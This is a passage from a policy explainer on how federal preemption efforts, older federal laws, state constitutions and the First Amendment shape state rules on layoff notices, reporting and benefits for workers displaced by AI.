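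Little of this has had a binding result. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The main court fight was over a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

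The group may well be right, but a threat can influence states without a court victory. MultiState reported that the possible loss of broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026. Colorado is a less clear example because its legislature had already postponed the law in August 2025, before the order.

### Is a layoff notice an "AI law"?

The order doesn't define what counts as a state AI law, but it directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may unconstitutionally compel "AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information". An insurer that uses AI to process claims is a deployer in the ordinary sense of the word, and California's SB 951 will make such an insurer describe the tasks that AI took over. An official who wanted to put SB 951 on the list could therefore cite the order's wording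 on disclosure.

SB 951 would be an odd target, because the order's complaints are mostly about rules that make AI products harder to build or sell, and SB 951 leaves companies free to build, sell and use whatever AI they like. New Jersey's proposed benefits for people displaced by AI would be an even less likely target, although the bill's penalty for employers that don't report their plans might attract attention. The rules for ordinary unemployment insurance don't mention AI.

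The threat to withhold grants is limited because most WIOA money reaches the states through a formula set by Congress and isn't discretionary. A state that relies on competitive federal grants to test training programs has more to lose.

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order can't do. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, states could still regulate how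 people use AI and enforce generally applicable laws.

Section 251 of the same draft would have amended the federal WARN Act to require employers to state in their layoff notices when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. Employers would also have had to describe the AI and how they used it, estimate the percentage of job losses due to it, and list any retraining they had offered beforehand. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), advised employers to worry less about preemption than about duties like this one.

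State notice laws would probably have remained in force alongside the federal duty. The WARN Act has always left other legal rights in place, which is why New York can require 90 days' notice when federal law requires 60. An employer subject to both state and federal requirements would only have had to complete another form.

Other parts of the draft addressed gaps that states have struggled to fill. The Labor Department would have published data on job-to-job moves for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and federal surveys would have included more questions about AI at work. The department would also have had a year to study assistance for workers displaced by AI, based on the trade program. None of these provisions would have provided benefits.

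In July the sponsors introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept a form of preemption but not the layoff duty. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no provision on layoffs. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reports.

| State measure | December 2025 order | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
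|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for AI developers | Likely target | Barred for three years | New rules barred in three areas |
| Layoff notices that ask about AI | Possible but weak target | Allowed | Allowed |
| Extra benefits for people displaced by AI | Unlikely target | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ordinary unemployment insurance | Not a target | Allowed | Allowed |

The November elections made broad preemption less likely. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. Under floor preemption, states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The July bill had not moved beyond its first committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so its sponsors will have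 to reintroduce it. Any new version will also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the order shows that he wants weaker state laws.

### Older federal laws

Federal laws unrelated to AI may be a greater obstacle to duties on employers. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides most state laws that relate to company benefit plans. In *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne* (1987), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a Maine law that required severance pay when a large plant closed. The court reasoned that an employer could make a single payment without running a continuing benefit plan.

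New Jersey's severance law looks similar because a formula sets each payment. A state would take a greater legal risk by requiring employers to set up a permanent fund for displaced staff and decide case by case who qualifies.

Federal law leaves some room for local rules on dismissal. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected restaurant groups' argument that federal labor law overrode New York City's just-cause rule for fast-food chains. A similar rule for offices would face more opposition because it would affect many more employers, but the decision suggests that the main obstacle is political.

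### States that forbid local guaranteed income

Arkansas banned local guaranteed income programs in 2023. Idaho (House Bill 438), Iowa (House File 2319) and South Dakota (Senate Bill 115) followed in 2024. Wisconsin's legislature passed a ban too, but Governor Tony Evers vetoed it.

These laws restrict how cities and counties use public money, so a charity can still pay people in Des Moines or Boise. They may also allow some payments to displaced workers. Iowa bans regular, unearned cash payments that people can spend on anything, but it exempts programs that require recipients to work or attend training. An Iowa city could probably pay a laid-off claims processor a monthly allowance during a bookkeeping course. Without a work or training requirement, it couldn't pay the same person while they looked for a job on their own, or support a freelancer who had lost their clients.

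Supporters of the bans argue that unconditional cash discourages work and that taxpayers across a state have a stake in how its cities spend money. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked slightly less, which gives the first argument some support. But that result is a better reason to choose the amount and the recipients carefully than to stop cities from trying. The bans also prevent small, local experiments that could show whether people who lose jobs to AI respond differently from the low-income residents in earlier pilots.

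Some states restrict local regulation much more broadly. A 2023 Texas law, House Bill 2127, bars cities from regulating in areas that several state codes cover, including labor, unless the state has authorized it. If Austin required severance pay for AI layoffs, the law would almost certainly block the requirement. A trial judge declared HB 2127 unconstitutional in 2023, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2025.

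### Harris County's halted payments

Texas had no specific ban on guaranteed income when Harris County, which includes Houston, planned one of the country's largest local programs. Uplift Harris would have paid $500 a month for 18 months to more than 1,900 low-income households, using $20.5 million in federal pandemic relief. The county chose recipients by lottery from tens of thousands of applicants.

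Attorney General Ken Paxton sued in April 2024. Lower courts let the program continue, but on April 23, one day before the first payments were due, the Texas Supreme Court ordered a temporary halt. On June 14 it extended the halt while the case went on.

The court relied on a clause in the Texas constitution that bars the legislature from letting a county "grant public money" to an individual. Texas courts allow such a payment if it mainly serves a public purpose, the government keeps enough control to make sure it does, and the public gets something in return. The state argued that unconditional payments could not meet these requirements. The court did not make a final ruling on the question, but it found the state's argument strong enough to justify stopping the payments. It also considered that the county probably would not get the money back if it lost the case.

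Harris County redesigned the program to limit what recipients could buy. Paxton sued again, and the payments never began.

The case matters outside Texas because most state constitutions have some limit on gifts of public money. The limits differ, and courts in many states interpret them loosely. Washington's constitution, for instance, makes an exception for the "necessary support of the poor and infirm". That might protect a payment to a call-center agent who has run out of savings but not one to a programmer with a year's salary in the bank. A program for everyone who loses a job to AI could therefore be harder to defend in court than one for people with low incomes, even though it would target job losses more precisely.

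A Texas city that wanted to help displaced workers could reduce the legal risk by paying for something specific, such as attendance at an approved course or the first months of a new job, but it would lose the speed and simplicity that make cash attractive. It could also leave the payments to nonprofits, as in OpenResearch's trial. In Ontario, the new government cancelled the province's pilot without needing a ban or a court ruling.

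### Can a state make a company admit that AI cost jobs?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to require speech as well as restrict it. In November 2026 Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to display a clear warning that its output might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul thought the bill might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic and expressive material that nobody expects to be factual.

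The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously. Two legislators had introduced it after Meta's AI made up sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues. Campbell found that trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill and warned of constitutional violations. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor. Hochul's veto doesn't establish what the First Amendment allows, because it isn't a court ruling and she also objected to the bill on practical grounds. Employers could still make a similar constitutional argument against a law that requires them to blame AI for layoffs.

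Companies would have a weaker case against a layoff-reporting rule than against the accuracy warning. The warning would have appeared to every user, next to the system's output, while a layoff report goes to a labor agency and concerns the employer's own staff. Governments routinely make companies report facts about themselves, such as wages and workplace injuries. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to rules that make businesses include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services in advertising. Layoff notices aren't advertising, but courts have often applied the test to other commercial disclosures.

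Courts may still block a law that has companies send the information to a government office. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment because they forced social media companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. The law made the companies report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In 2015 another appeals court struck down a federal rule that made companies state publicly that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The judges thought the required wording implied that the companies were morally responsible for the war.

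An employer could argue that California's mandatory heading, "This notice is for a technology displacement", does something similar. The number of jobs and their titles are plain facts, but whether AI was a "substantial" cause is partly a judgment, and unions and companies disagree strongly about it. Because job losses are hard to attribute to AI, these laws are easier to challenge in court.

New York's annual reporting bill looks safer in this respect. The labor department would publish totals, and some of the questions are about how businesses use AI. Businesses can answer those without taking a position on why anyone lost a job.

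### Which state's rule covers a remote worker?

Suppose a programmer lives in Tennessee, reports to a manager in Manhattan and loses the job in a large layoff. Tennessee pays the unemployment benefits, but the right to notice usually depends on the site where the worker is based. New York counts remote workers who are based at a site in the state, so it should include the programmer when deciding whether the layoff is large enough to require notice. A programmer who lives in Buffalo and reports to an office in Ohio could claim New York's unemployment benefits but probably wouldn't be entitled to its 90 days' notice.

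Under federal regulations, workers who travel or work away from the employer's regular sites are counted at the site that is their home base, assigns their work or receives their reports. The Labor Department wrote this rule with salespeople, bus drivers and railroad workers in mind, and judges have disagreed about whether it also covers people who always work from home. Cal-WARN applies to establishments in California and doesn't mention remote workers, so their status under it is even less certain.

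What counts as a remote employee's work site can decide whether anyone gets notice of a layoff. If a company with 300 remote employees in 30 states lays off 100 of them, federal law clearly requires notice only if at least 50 of those laid off belong to one site and make up at least a third of its staff. The layoff meets that test if all 300 report to the head office, but not if each home counts as a separate site. John Philo, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, which represents workers, told Bloomberg Government that laid-off people, especially remote and technology workers, often complain that they received no notice.

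A state can also overreach by regulating beyond its borders, which can violate the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce. The December 2025 order accuses some states of doing this. The Supreme Court was fairly lenient toward states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. New York could easily justify requiring a company to report on its New York jobs, but it would have more trouble justifying a demand for figures on the company's staff in Texas, which a literal reading of the reporting bill might allow.

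### One national rule or many state ones?

Obernolte and Trahan argued for a "clear national framework" in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For layoff reporting, the best argument for a national framework is that a single rule would produce numbers officials could compare. A national definition would replace the different ones in California's law and New York's bill, and remote workers would be counted wherever they lived.

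A single rule could also reduce costs for employers. At least four states passed new or revised layoff notice laws in 2025, Bloomberg Government reported, and 15 have requirements similar to the federal ones. But Brooke Tabshouri, a lawyer who has helped companies send notices in several states, said the main contents are "largely the same", so using different forms probably adds only modest costs. Different taxes or severance rules would be a bigger burden, because they could affect where a company hires.

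State governments mostly defend their laws by pointing out that Congress has passed nothing. When Newsom signed California's worker protections in September, he said the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", according to ABC News. Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut said states could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C.", Giella reported. They have a point, since a federal bill to extend the WARN Act to employers with 50 workers and require 90 days' notice had no Republican cosponsors in December 2025, when New York law already did both.

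States have also tested policies that Congress later adopted. Wisconsin passed the country's first unemployment insurance law in 1932, three years before the federal system. But people can learn from these differences only if states measure results in comparable ways, and so far states haven't agreed on what counts as an AI layoff. There is a good case for a single national definition and set of figures, while letting states keep different benefits, training programs and severance rules until it's clear which work best. A federal minimum that states can exceed would allow both, as the WARN Act has for decades.

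The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill from Senators Warner and Hawley, would provide the national figures. The Senate version would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they laid off substantially because of AI, how many they hired because of it, how many vacant positions they decided not to fill, and how many workers they are retraining. The department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to some private companies.

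Unlike the June draft's layoff notice, this report wouldn't depend on a mass layoff, so it could show when a company shrank by leaving jobs empty. It would be the closest federal equivalent to New York's annual reporting bill, but with quarterly figures. Like that bill, it would rely on managers' estimates, and it would miss small private firms unless the department included them.

Democrats Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs and Guam's Republican delegate, James Moylan, introduced the House version in June 2026, according to Giella. Jacobs argued that Congress needed the data because nobody yet knew "when, how or to what extent" AI would change the economy. Support from both parties gives the bill better prospects than most labor legislation, but neither chamber has passed it. Both versions expire in January, along with the FRONTIER Act. States could get comparable figures without waiting for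 a new version. If Hochul signs New York's reporting bill, the New York and California labor departments could agree to ask employers the same questions.
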